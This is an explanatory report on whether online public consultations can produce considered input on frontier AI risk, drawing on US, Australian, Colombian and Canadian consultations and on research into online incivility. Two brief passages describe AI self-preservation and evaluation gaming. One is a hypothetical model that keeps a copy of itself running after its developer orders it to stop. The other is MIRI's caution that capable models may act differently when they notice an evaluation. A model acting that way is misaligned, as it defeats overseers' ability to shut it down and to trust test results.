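# Can online public consultations produce considered input on frontier AI risk?

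## What would count as considered public input on frontier AI risk?

In an online public consultation, a government, company or other body asks people for their views over the internet before making a decision. Since 2023, governments on several continents have consulted the public about artificial intelligence (AI), as have some of the companies that build it. Some invite written comments through a web page. Others recruit a few hundred people to read briefing papers, talk in small groups and question experts, a method that began in person and later moved partly online.

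Most of these exercises asked about AI in general, such as how chatbots should behave or what a national AI strategy should contain. Few asked about the risk of very large-scale harm from the most powerful models. Much of the evidence on whether the public can give useful advice about that risk therefore comes from related questions, and its value depends on how closely each question relates to the risk.

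### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program and answer questions across many subjects, while a narrower system might only read X-rays. The group changes as models improve, but legislators need a fixed threshold. California set one in 2025 with a law called SB 53. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including later fine-tuning. The threshold is only a proxy for capability, and the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that more efficient methods could produce riskier models with less computing power than that.

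Frontier AI risk means severe harm that such models could cause. SB 53 puts numbers on severity: the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) speaks of a "catastrophic risk" where a model could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), lists the scenarios that the law has in view, and they match the three kinds of harm that recur in policy debates:

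- Help with weapons. A group without the necessary expertise gets a model to design a new biological weapon.
- Cyberattacks. In November 2026 attackers struck Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), said that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools had enabled it. Investigators had not finished their work.
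- Loss of human control. A model whose developer orders it to stop keeps a copy of itself running on computers that the developer cannot reach. This example is hypothetical.

"Frontier AI risk", as used here, excludes job losses, biased decisions and invasions of privacy, though these are serious. Other documents cover a wider range of risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, also covers "systemic" risks, including effects on the labour market and human autonomy, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. A consultation on "AI risk" may therefore collect thousands of views on employment and hardly any on weapons.

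### Decisions still open in late 2026

Public views could bear on several decisions that politicians had not yet made in early December 2026. In the United States, members of Congress had proposed three bills on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but their methods differ. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the government to require limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem.

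Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027, and the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Under the plan, according to the Prime Minister's Office, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should stay out of the hands of bad actors. The plan leaves much to settle, including how soon developers should report incidents and how much to tell the public about a danger that nobody has yet fixed. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

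A smaller decision pending in California is whether to update SB 53's thresholds. The Carnegie Endowment notes that from 2027 a state department must produce annual reports that inform that decision.

Each of these decisions involves both technical questions and value judgments. Specialists can test whether a model gives useful help to someone growing a pathogen. Public input could inform the value judgment about how much of that danger a society should accept in return for faster medical research, though people disagree about how well non-experts can judge such matters.

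### Three properties to keep apart

Considered input consists of views that people have formed after learning the relevant facts and weighing opposing reasons, and that are specific enough to inform a decision. "AI must be safe" is too vague to help the drafters of the SAFE AI Act, even if its author thought about it for a long time. A more useful response would be "The regulator should block a model that fails the weapons test even if a foreign rival has already released a similar one", because it expresses a preference on a trade-off the drafters face.

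Whether the input represents the public is a separate question, which depends on who took part and how they came to do so. When people choose for themselves whether to join (self-selection), those with strong views, spare time or a stake in the outcome are overrepresented. *Strategies of Public Consultation* (Fishkin, 2006) describes a *Time* magazine poll that invited the world to vote for the person of the century in several categories. Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, led by a wide margin in every category, including entertainer, because people in Turkey had organised to vote for him.

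Another criterion is influence, meaning whether the input changes a decision. The evidence for it is what the body that asked for views later did with them and whether it reported what it did.

Public input can be considered, representative or influential without being the other two. Suppose, as an invented example, that a ministry asks whether a regulator should have the power to block any model that fails a test of whether it gives help with biological weapons. A retired virologist studies the draft, works through the best objections and sends in six pages recommending that a second laboratory repeat a failed test before a ban takes effect. The response is considered, but it comes from one unusual person, and an official files it unread. A polling firm telephones 2,000 adults at random, and 70 percent say yes, most of them having never heard of such tests before the call. The poll represents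 the public quite well, but few of the answers are considered, and the ministry ignores it too. Finally, an industry group writes a form letter, and 40,000 supporters forward it without reading the draft. The letters are neither considered nor representative, but they influence the minister, who drops the power from the bill.

A consultation can do well on one criterion and badly on the others, so saying it "worked" means little without specifying the criterion.

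### Raw and considered opinion

An opinion poll can reduce self-selection because the pollster chooses whom to ask. In *Nation in a Room*, Fishkin accepts that good polls accurately reflect the state of opinion, but on a complicated subject there may be little opinion to reflect. One cause is what the economist Anthony Downs called rational ignorance. A person with one vote among millions gains almost nothing by studying the details of a policy. The same reasoning applies to AI model testing, which few people encounter in daily life.

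People also answer questions on which they have no view. George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", and large percentages gave an opinion even though the act did not exist. Fishkin recounts that the *Washington Post* later repeated the exercise by asking about the act's "repeal". It told half the sample that President Clinton wanted the repeal and the other half that the Republican Congress did. Respondents had only the supporter's name to go on, so they were reacting to that name.

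Fishkin calls opinion of this sort "raw". He calls opinion "refined" when people have first deliberated, meaning they have reflected on a wide range of competing views backed by sincere arguments and reasonably accurate information. Considered input, as defined above, is refined opinion that is also specific enough to use.

Opinion can stay raw because people know little about an issue, because they hold false beliefs, or because they hold true beliefs that leave out the obvious counter-argument. Fishkin's example of the last is advertising for "clean coal", which compares it with dirty coal and leaves out wind power and gas. An AI developer could do the same by truthfully stating that its new model refuses more dangerous requests than the last one did, without mentioning how much more the new model can do when it complies. Political actors can exploit any of these problems to steer opinion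 towards an outcome that better-informed people would reject.

In a 2003 exercise on American foreign policy, only 18 percent of participants knew or guessed beforehand that foreign aid took up 1 percent or less of the federal budget. Afterwards 64 percent did. The group had begun by wanting to cut or end foreign aid, and a majority finished by wanting more of it. The result shows that the first view rested partly on a mistake about aid's share of the budget, but not that the second view was right. Fishkin devised the method used, so he is not a neutral judge.

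Hashim and colleagues report that a poll for the newsletter *Transformer* found that voters want the next US president to back a slowdown in AI. That is useful to a candidate, because people will vote on their raw opinions. It is much less useful to someone choosing between a licence for each model and a cap on the growth of capabilities, because either could count as a slowdown. Refined opinion has the opposite weakness, since Fishkin concedes that it is "counter-factual" and describes what the public would think under conditions that most people will never experience.

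### Five ways of asking

In an open comment process, a public body publishes questions or proposals and anyone may send a written response. The US government's 2024 request for comments on powerful models that anyone can download was fairly close to the topic of frontier AI risk. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares that request with consultations in Australia and Colombia.

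In opinion mapping, participants vote on many short statements by choosing to agree, disagree or skip. Software such as Polis, the best-known platform, then uses the pattern of votes to find groups of like-minded people and the points on which those groups agree.

In a deliberative poll, a sample of people answer a survey, read balanced material, talk in small groups with a moderator and question competing experts. They then answer the same survey again so the organisers can measure how their answers changed.

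Organisers choose the members of a citizens' assembly by lottery, known as sortition, usually with quotas so that the members match the population on traits such as age and region. The members meet over several days, hear evidence and write recommendations. Kettleborough's *The People’s Assembly for Nature* describes a British assembly on nature in which 103 people did this over a series of weekends.

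In a collective-input experiment, a company tries using public views to set priorities or rules for its AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran one in which 1,000 people helped draft principles for AI (Siu, 2025, *Let the Public Govern AI*).

| Format | Who may join | Time each person spends | Do participants talk to each other? | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open comment process | Anyone | From minutes to weeks, as they choose | No, as a rule | Written responses, often with an official summary |
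| Opinion mapping | Usually anyone with the link; sometimes a recruited sample | Minutes | No; they vote on each other's statements | A map of opinion groups and shared views |
| Deliberative poll | A sample that the organisers recruit | A weekend, or about an hour a week for several weeks online | Yes, in small groups | Survey results before and after |
| Citizens' assembly | People chosen by lot | Several days, often over weekends | Yes, at length | Written recommendations |
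| Collective-input experiment | Whomever the company recruits | From minutes to days | Depends on the method | Priorities or draft rules for a model |

The last row overlaps with the others because it describes who is asking and for what purpose. For example, Meta's Community Forums on chatbots and AI agents are company experiments that are also deliberative polls, with samples from several countries, briefing material, small groups and sessions with experts.

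### How much power the participants get

None of these formats determines how much say the participants have. Practitioners specify that with the Spectrum of Public Participation, a scale from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2). The organiser makes a different promise at each level of the scale (IAP2, 2018). A government deciding whether a regulator may block AI models could choose any of the five levels.

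At the lowest level, *inform*, the government would explain the problem and the options and promise only to keep people informed. At the next level, *consult*, it would ask for reactions to a draft, listen, and report back on how the responses influenced the decision. At the *involve* level, it would work with people throughout, so that their concerns shaped the options. At the *collaborate* level, members of the public would help write the options and pick the preferred one, and the government would follow their advice as far as possible. At the highest level, *empower*, the public would make the decision, and the government would promise, "We will implement what you decide."

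IAP2 regards different levels as legitimate depending on the goals, the time available and the degree of public concern, so a higher level is not automatically better. A government facing an emergency over a dangerous model, for example, might have time only to inform the public. But the scale can be used to hold organisers to their promises. Even *consult*, the level that normally covers comment pages and surveys, includes a promise to explain what difference the responses made. Aaronson and Moreno used the scale to assess the American, Australian and Colombian consultations and found that officials did not give this explanation.

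Landscape Partnership's *Spectrum of Public Participation* warns that the scale shows participation at its best and leaves out the insincere kind, in which an organiser invites views after making up its mind. The scale also measures only how much power the public has, not how carefully people have thought about the question. A binding referendum on frontier AI would reach the top level even if most voters had given the question five minutes' thought. A citizens' assembly that deliberated for weeks would rank lower if a minister was free to ignore its report.

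IAP2 is revising the levels. A working group submitted its recommendations in late July 2026, according to the consultancy JPW Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026), whose author took part in the discussions. The group recommended removing *inform*, on the grounds that one-way communication gives people no influence over a decision, and renaming *consult* "providing input", partly because "consult" carries legal weight in many countries. IAP2 had not adopted the changes when JPW Communications described them.

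## What do governments receive when they ask for comments on AI?

Open comment processes are cheap to run, and American agencies have long used them because a 1946 law requires agencies to invite comments before a new rule takes effect, according to Aaronson and Moreno. Agencies also invite comments to gather evidence and ideas before anyone has drafted a rule. The 2024 US request for comments on downloadable models was of this kind, and it came closer to frontier AI risk than any other comment process described here.

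### From notice to report

Model weights are the numbers inside an AI model that determine what it produces. Anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model without the developer knowing. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to consult the public about "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The order defined these as large, general models that are good at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or could easily be modified to be good at them. Its examples matched the three kinds of frontier AI risk: help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

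The task went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the department that advises the president on information policy.

1. **Notice.** NTIA put its questions on its website on 21 February 2024, and the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, carried them on 26 February. The notice, NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), also contained definitions and several paragraphs on the benefits and risks of open models.
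2. **Publicity.** NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, had announced the consultation in a speech to a Washington policy group in December. He promoted it in another speech on 21 March, six days before the deadline.
3. **Submission.** People could comment online or by post until 27 March. They could skip questions, and NTIA asked them to give the number of each question they answered. It posted the comments publicly.
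4. **Sorting.** Staff used the comments by subject, such as public safety or competition.
5. **Report.** The results appeared in July as NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the president that NTIA said was based "in large part" on the comments and on its meetings with experts.

*Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025) counts nine main questions and 52 sub-questions in NTIA's request for comments. Most of them called for specialist knowledge. NTIA asked how long an open model takes to match a closed one, whether anyone can regain control of weights after their release, and whether the computing power used to build a model is a good measure of its risk. Someone with no technical training could more easily answer how to balance innovation, competition and security, but that question came in the eighth group of nine.

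### Comments on open model weights

NTIA (2024) counted 332 comments. After removing duplicates, Aaronson counted 326, of which 241 (74 percent) came from individuals. Firms sent 30, think tanks and research institutions 25, non-profits 17 and trade associations 9. About a third of the individuals stayed anonymous. Most of those who gave their names had a direct stake in the subject, for example as engineers or artists, and very few wrote as consumers.

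Most people answered only one or two questions. Databricks, a company that sells data and AI services, was one of the few respondents to answer all of them. A few individuals sent in tweets or artwork.

Most commenters favoured open models, though many also listed dangers. Aaronson compares this with a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people, in which 23 percent supported releasing powerful models openly, 47 percent opposed it and 30 percent did not know. The pollsters had given respondents a short summary of each side's case, including the danger of biological weapons. Because the commenters were self-selected, their support for openness is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

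The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation in Berkeley that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, sent ten pages on the day of the deadline. MIRI (2024) answered the questions by number. It thought the models of the time were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, and wanted to set a precedent for later ones. Its case rested on three claims:

- Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, or rule out an ability afterwards, because users keep finding techniques that get more out of the same model.
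- Anyone who holds the weights can cheaply remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.
- A developer cannot take weights back after releasing them.

MIRI concluded that developers should release weights only when they can be confident of causing no significant harm. It described a test in which an evaluator uses every feasible technique to get the model's help with a task such as developing a biological weapon. If the evaluator fails, and has good reason to think the attempt drew out the model's full abilities, the model might be safe to release. MIRI cautioned that more capable models may notice such an evaluation and behave differently during it.

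MIRI also conceded that keeping weights private shuts out independent researchers who could make AI safer, and it counted this as a reason for making the models of 2024 more open. MIRI gave specific advice and weighed reasons against its own position, so its submission qualifies as considered input, although MIRI exists to prevent this kind of harm.

Other comments are much shorter. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) quotes one from a later US consultation: "Please bring some data centers to Utah!" The writer states a preference but gives no reason and mentions no drawbacks, such as the electricity that data centres use. An official could count it as support for data centres but would learn little else from it.

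Even the experts' answers did not form a discussion. When NTIA asked how far open models lag behind closed ones, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated about a year and a half. MIRI estimated roughly two years, and the company Unlearn.AI said six months to a year. Stability AI, a developer of open models, wrote that the gap had shrunk from about 28 months to between eight and ten. Meta thought a general estimate was impossible. Withers (2024) argued in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag in future.

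The size of the gap matters because it determines how much warning a government gets after a dangerous ability appears in a closed model and before anyone can download a model that has it. But the commenters wrote separately, and none had to explain why its figure for the gap differed from the others, so NTIA's staff had to make sense of the differences.

### Australia, Colombia and the effect of design

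Australia and Colombia asked about AI in general, so their results are only indirectly relevant to frontier AI risk, but they show how differently two governments can run the same format. The table lists both countries alongside the North American cases.

| Consultation | Time to reply | Responses | Largest group | Closeness to frontier AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, responsible AI, 2023 | About nine weeks | 510 | Individuals, 36% of published responses | Distant |
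| Colombia, AI roadmap, 2024 | About a week | 73 | Academics, 57.5% | Distant |
| US, open model weights, 2024 | About a month | 326 | Individuals, 74% | Close |
| US, AI Action Plan, 2025 | About five weeks | 10,068 | Individuals, about 93% | Some overlap |
| Canada, AI transparency, 2026 | Two months | Government report promised | Government report promised | Partly close |

Australia's industry department published a discussion paper on 1 June 2023 and took submissions until 4 August. It also held a virtual town hall for 345 people and 11 roundtables with a combined attendance of 204, so attendance at the live events exceeded the number of written submissions. Aaronson and Moreno could not establish who attended because the department released no details. Firms sent about 24 percent of the 447 submissions the department published, and research bodies and non-profits each sent between 14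 and 15 percent.

During the consultation, a Royal Commission reported on Robodebt, a scheme in which the government had unlawfully used an automated system to claim money back from welfare recipients. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal made people more willing to comment on AI. They also found that the background material assumed some familiarity with AI governance, and that some respondents skipped questions.

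Colombia's science ministry released a draft roadmap for the ethical and sustainable adoption of AI on 27 January 2024 and took comments on it from 29 January to 6 February. It did not attach the draft to its call for comments, and one respondent reported trouble finding it. The ministry posted about the consultation on social media on 1 February, five days before it closed.

The ministry used an online form that asked for personal details such as ethnicity, disability and sex, which most comment processes do not collect. The answers could have shown which parts of the population were missing, but 73 replies left little to analyse. Academics sent 42 of the replies, and civil society organisations sent three. The ministry said it had consulted through its official channels and invited other state bodies. It published the final roadmap six days after the consultation closed.

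A comparison of only two countries can't show how much of the gap in turnout came from the time allowed, the publicity or the scandal. Australia received the most submissions of the three countries that Aaronson and Moreno studied, although it had the smallest population. But in all three, far less than 1 percent of the population took part.

### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to write an AI Action Plan, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments from 6 February to 15 March. It asked broadly about priorities for AI policy and received 10,068 submissions. In a White House press release the office's director, Michael Kratsios, said the "huge volume" reflected Americans' deep interest in the future of AI.

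Most of that interest concerned copyright. The think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) used AI to sort the submissions, and its *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) reports that 9,313 came from individuals. About 95 percent of these related to copyright, and many focused on the effects on artists. IFP judged over 90 percent of the individual submissions to be extremely short, negative in tone and without substance. Carvão and colleagues call the whole set a "representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI", but that is hard to accept because the writers were self-selected and nearly all the individuals wrote about copyright.

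The two analyses also differ on how many comments had any substance, probably because they used different standards. Carvão and colleagues told an AI model to discard comments that were unserious, off-topic or too vague, and it removed 485, about 5 percent of the total. A one-line demand that AI companies pay artists for their work expresses an opinion on policy, which was enough for Carvão and colleagues to keep it, but it isn't the kind of worked-out proposal IFP wanted. Neither analysis tested whether commenters had considered opposing arguments.

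Carvão and colleagues describe 463 short responses from individuals who strongly opposed the current direction of AI but gave no detailed recommendations. Many said that using creative work to train AI was theft. Others feared for jobs, the environment or national security, and they called for stronger legal protection, stricter regulation or even a halt to AI development.

Organisations had different priorities from individuals, whose main concern was copyright. IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations from 721 of the organisations' submissions. The most common topics were regulation and standards, infrastructure (1,129 recommendations), and data and intellectual property. Many large technology companies and investors wanted a federal law to override state AI laws. Civil rights groups asked for audits of biased systems and a way for people to challenge those systems' decisions about them. The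 IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, examined 755 submissions from organisations and found them split between those that put innovation first and those that wanted more federal safeguards. It also noted that the final plan gave no guidance on copyright.

Neither analysis reports how often catastrophic risk came up. The closest topics IFP counted are gathering evidence about AI's risks, with 605 recommendations, and security, with 721. Both are broader than frontier AI risk, since they include system malfunctions and the theft of model weights. One recommendation could also count under several topics. IFP found that the companies building frontier AI tended to avoid the topic of evidence about risks.

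Carvão and colleagues classed writers who give priority to long-term and catastrophic risks as "safety advocates". They describe this group as smaller than the others and name Anthropic as its most vocal member. Anthropic proposed that the government develop tests of whether powerful models threaten national security, and that companies be required to run such tests if evidence of critical risks emerged. Any count of safety advocates would need caution, because when the researchers compared how two AI models sorted the writers, the models agreed on almost every writer's type of institution but on only about 85 percent of the writers' views.

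### Canada's questions about incidents and agents

Canada's consultation on AI transparency ran from 23 July to 23 September 2026. *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026), from the federal innovation department, ISED, lists five areas in which the government might act. Three of them are marking AI-generated content, telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, and describing what a system can and cannot do. The other two come closer to frontier AI risk. The government asked how to track serious incidents involving AI and how to keep better track of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

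People could fill in an anonymous survey or email comments, and a discussion paper provided background. ISED said it might use AI to process the replies if there were many, and promised to publish a "What We Heard" report.

The digital rights group OpenMedia (2026) has published its own submission, which weighs some costs. OpenMedia supports telling people when they are dealing with AI, but warns that constant notices would cause "disclosure fatigue". So it wants companies to give notice only where it matters, such as when a system makes a consequential decision or a person could appeal to a human. It also objects to placing the proposed regulator inside a ministry whose main interest is promoting investment in AI.

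### What officials can learn from comments

The format's main strength is that people can tell the government about something it has missed without waiting for an invitation. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA about Evo, an AI model for designing DNA. Less than a month after its release, someone had further trained it on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. Evo has 7 billion parameters, or weights. The president's definition of a dual-use model sets a minimum of "tens of billions", so a government that relied on it would have overlooked Evo. NTIA wrote in its report that sufficiently capable biological tools of any size deserved discussion.

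Companies can also supply facts from their own operations. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were misusing its models. It said this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own computers. This is useful evidence about the danger of open weights, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to offer it, because it sells access to closed models.

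Comments also leave a public record, which researchers can use to check what companies asked for. IFP turned the Action Plan submissions into a searchable database. The endnotes of NTIA's report quote many commenters by name, although Aaronson wrote that the report included no details of the public response. In a single note, NTIA cited 17 comments on whether to judge open models by the risk they add beyond existing technology. All 17 came from organisations or groups of researchers, while individuals had sent three-quarters of the comments overall.

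### Why few comments weigh opposing reasons

No one has measured how many of these commenters considered opposing views, and some may have thought at length before writing a short comment. Still, several features of the format make people unlikely to weigh reasons in writing.

Responding to a consultation can take a lot of work. Commenters on open weights had about a month to address 52 sub-questions, and Aaronson found that some seemed confused by them. Rational ignorance also affects what people write about. An illustrator whose work is in a training set has a strong reason to write about copyright and almost none to study tests for biological weapons.

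People with the time and knowledge to write long comments are often paid to argue for one side. Databricks told NTIA that the benefits of open models "substantially outweigh" the added risks, even for the most capable models. It may be right, but a company that promotes open models has little incentive to make the best case against them.

No one has to reply to an objection. Aaronson notes that people can read each other's comments once they are public, but cannot really interact or look for agreement. For example, MIRI and Databricks gave opposite advice about the most powerful models, and neither had to respond to the other.

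Aaronson and Moreno recommend simpler background material, including videos, as well as wider publicity and regular online town halls. Better material would help with the first of these problems, but it would not make commenters address each other's arguments. A government would have to let them reply to one another for that to happen, and they might then trade insults.

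## Do open online discussions turn hostile, and do length limits matter?

If NTIA had let commenters reply to one another, MIRI and Databricks could have challenged each other's advice on open models, but strangers could also have insulted them both. Researchers call such hostility incivility. Rains and colleagues (2017), who studied readers discussing stories on a local newspaper's website, use the term for anything that conveys "an unnecessarily disrespectful tone toward the discussion forum, its participants, or its topics".

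Nearly all the evidence on incivility comes from discussions of news and party politics. None of the main studies set out to examine discussions of AI, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen in a forum on frontier AI risk.

### How a flame war develops

In a threaded discussion, each reply appears beneath the comment it answers. A flame war is a series of hostile replies, each provoking the next. Suppose a ministry opens a forum on whether a regulator should be able to block AI models that fail a weapons test. A woman supports the power, and a man replies first, calling her a fantasist who has watched too many films. She answers that he must work for an AI company. His friends join in, and because the site ranks threads by activity, it moves the thread to the top of the page. A nurse who came to ask how the test works decides not to post. After two days, only three of the thread's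 60 messages are about the test.

Hostility does spread through real threads. *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues, 2017) analysed 16.5 million comments posted on CNN.com between December 2012 and August 2013. When readers had flagged none of the first four posts in a thread as abusive, a newcomer who wrote the fifth had a 2 percent chance of being flagged. The chance was 7 percent when readers had flagged one of the four, and 49 percent when they had flagged all four.

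Some articles provoke everybody, which could explain part of that rise, so Cheng and colleagues also compared pairs of threads under the same article. In threads whose opening post was flagged, readers flagged 9.6 percent of later posts by other people, compared with 5.9 percent in threads whose opening post was not flagged.

Hostile messages may also get more attention. SPSP's *American Politicians Have Become Less Civil on Twitter Over Time* reports that members of the US Congress became 23 percent less civil on Twitter between 2009 and 2019, and that their more inflammatory tweets received more likes and retweets. A doctoral thesis, *Social media and democratic deliberation* (2025), describes a similar pattern among British politicians across 4 million tweets. Their language became more emotive, and this earned more engagement. A consultation site would give hostile comments this extra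 attention only if it ranked comments by votes or activity.

The evidence that other people then leave is weaker. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants wrote an average of 29 words under the most hostile conditions and 44 under the calmest, but the difference was not statistically significant. If people do leave, the remaining comments represent the public less well.

### How common incivility is

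Estimates vary widely because researchers count different things.

| Discussion | What researchers counted | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| CNN.com comments, 2012–13 | Posts that readers flagged | 3.5% |
| CNN.com comments, 2012–13 | Posts that moderators deleted | 23% |
| Replies to members of Congress on Twitter, 2017–18 | Posts that software classed as uncivil | About 4% |
| Experiment, calmest conditions | Posts that two raters classed as trolling | 35% |
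| Experiment, most hostile conditions | Posts that two raters classed as trolling | 68% |

The CNN.com and experimental figures come from Cheng and colleagues, and the Twitter figure comes from Philadelphia magazine's *Penn Study Finds People Who Send Longer Tweets Are Less Mean*. The 23 percent figure overstates the amount of abuse at CNN.com because moderators often deleted entire discussions, while the 3.5 percent figure understates it because readers overlooked some abuse. The experimental rates are high partly because the raters counted irrelevant remarks as trolling, including a polite prediction that Ted Cruz would become president.

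The topic also matters. On CNN.com, readers flagged about 4 percent of posts in the health, justice and world news sections but only about 2 percent in the technology and politics sections. That is mildly encouraging for a forum on AI, although the comments were posted when few people argued about AI.

### Hostile people and hostile situations

Cheng and colleagues tested whether circumstances could lead ordinary people to troll. They recruited 667 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, and first used a quiz to put some of them in a bad mood. Everyone had five minutes to answer 15 questions. One group unscrambled easy words such as "PAPHY", while the other got harder ones such as "DEANYON" and were then told that they had scored far below average.

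Each person then had to comment on an article urging women to vote for Hillary Clinton. Some saw three abusive comments at the top of the page and others saw three mild ones. With an easy quiz and mild comments, 35 percent of the participants' own posts were trolling. A hard quiz or abusive comments alone raised the share to just under half, and both together raised it to 68 percent. The participants were paid and had to post something, so these rates are weak evidence of how often people troll by choice. But the researchers set the quiz difficulty and the opening comments, so it is reasonable to attribute the increase to those two factors.

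In *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, Bor and Petersen (2021) found that hostile political discussion came mainly from people who seek status, are drawn to politics and are just as hostile offline. Across eight studies with 8,434 participants, they found little support for the popular idea that people behave worse online because human psychology is suited to face-to-face conversation. They also offer initial evidence that online discussion feels worse partly because more people can see what these hostile individuals write.

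The two findings are compatible because Bor and Petersen compared online with offline behaviour, while Cheng and colleagues compared different online situations. A bad-tempered opening could just as well spoil a town hall meeting. The CNN.com records support both accounts. People with no earlier flags wrote 26 percent of the flagged posts, so ordinary users contributed much of the abuse, but repeat offenders wrote the rest. When Cheng and colleagues tried to predict which posts would be flagged, the preceding posts in the discussion were a better predictor than the writer's identity.

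*Online and uncivil* (Coe, Kenski and Rains, 2014) found that frequent commenters on a newspaper's website were more civil than infrequent ones, and that uncivil commenters were no less likely to support their claims with evidence. A moderator who deletes rude comments may therefore also delete considered input.

Newer studies link online hostility to events and conditions outside the forum. Hebbelstrup Rye Rasmussen and Petersen (2023), in *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, traced the major shifts in hostility on Twitter during the 2020 US election year to offline political events. Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026), in *Social media users experience more political hostility...*, surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries and found that users reported encountering more hostility where economic inequality was greater and democracy weaker. Their data are observational, so inequality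 may not be the cause. Still, the same forum design could produce a calm discussion in one country or month and a hostile one in another, for example if the forum opened just after an AI-assisted cyberattack.

### Character caps on posts

Short messages leave little room for explanation, which might make people ruder. Twitter (now X) provided a test in November 2017, when it doubled the maximum length of a tweet from 140 to 280 characters. In Good Authority's *Twitter got somewhat more civil when tweets doubled in length*, Kokil Jaidka, Alvin Zhou and Yphtach Lelkes describe their study of almost 400,000 replies to members of Congress from the 100 days before the change and the 100 days after it.

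The researchers trained software to recognise incivility (abuse, racist slurs or threats), justification (usually a link to a source) and constructive discussion, such as checking facts or proposing solutions. They separately counted replies that showed empathy and respect for other people's views. After the change, replies were less uncivil and more polite, and more of them gave reasons or checked facts. Civility improved by only about 1.5 percentage points, according to Philadelphia magazine.

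Empathy and respect declined. Lelkes told the magazine that people could previously tell someone to screw off, but now "you can tell them why to screw off". This may help to explain both results, since someone can use the extra space to give reasons and still show contempt for the other side. Lelkes also conceded that the software could not judge whether people used evidence honestly.

Twitter also reported a rise in politeness after it raised its limit to 280 characters, with 54 percent more messages containing "please", according to 9to5Mac's *280 character limit has made Twitter users more polite* (2018). But only 12 percent of tweets were longer than the old limit allowed.

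A longer character limit did not change every kind of political language. *Blameocracy* (2025) examines how often politicians' tweets assigned blame or credit, and finds no sudden increase in blame when Twitter doubled the limit. This qualifies Jaidka and colleagues' finding but does not contradict it, because blaming a rival is not necessarily uncivil and the tweets were politicians' own, not replies to them.

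The Twitter study compares two very low limits. A post of 280 characters holds about 50 words, so the study can't show what would happen if a forum allowed 500 words. People might explain themselves better, or they might stop reading each other's posts. Gligorić, Anderson and West (2019), in *Causal Effects of Brevity on Style and Success in Social Media*, found that some trimming helps. They paid people to shorten 60 tweets of 250 characters to nine lengths without losing the meaning. Others then cast 27,000 votes on which version would get more retweets. Versions that were 10 to 20 percent shorter did best, and the advantage disappeared once the cuts went beyond 30 to 40 percent. Expected retweets measure appeal rather than thoughtfulness, but appeal still matters in a consultation because comments can't inform people who don't finish reading them.

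The benefits of a higher character limit may also fade. In *Anticipated versus Actual Effects of Platform Design Change*, Gligorić, Częstochowska and colleagues (2022) followed a 1 percent sample of tweets from January 2017 to October 2019. Users who had been squeezing their thoughts into 140 characters had more room at first, but over time people began squeezing them into 280. Jaidka and colleagues stopped after 100 days, so they could not see whether the gain in civility lasted once users had adjusted. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Brevity is the Soul of Twitter*, Lelkes himself has warned against applying the civility result to other platforms, because they differ from Twitter in too many other ways.

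### Page caps and speaking limits

A page or character cap on formal submissions is meant to limit how much officials have to read. The Twitter research has little bearing on such caps, because people who write to a ministry are not replying to each other. But a tight cap may lead people to leave out some of their reasoning. If MIRI had been limited to two pages instead of the ten it used, it might have kept its main argument and dropped its concession about independent researchers.

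A cap would also not fix the most common weakness in the comments on the AI Action Plan, because IFP judged that most individual submissions were already extremely short. A cap would mainly restrict organisations. A ministry that wants to save staff time could instead ask for a one-page summary and leave the rest uncapped.

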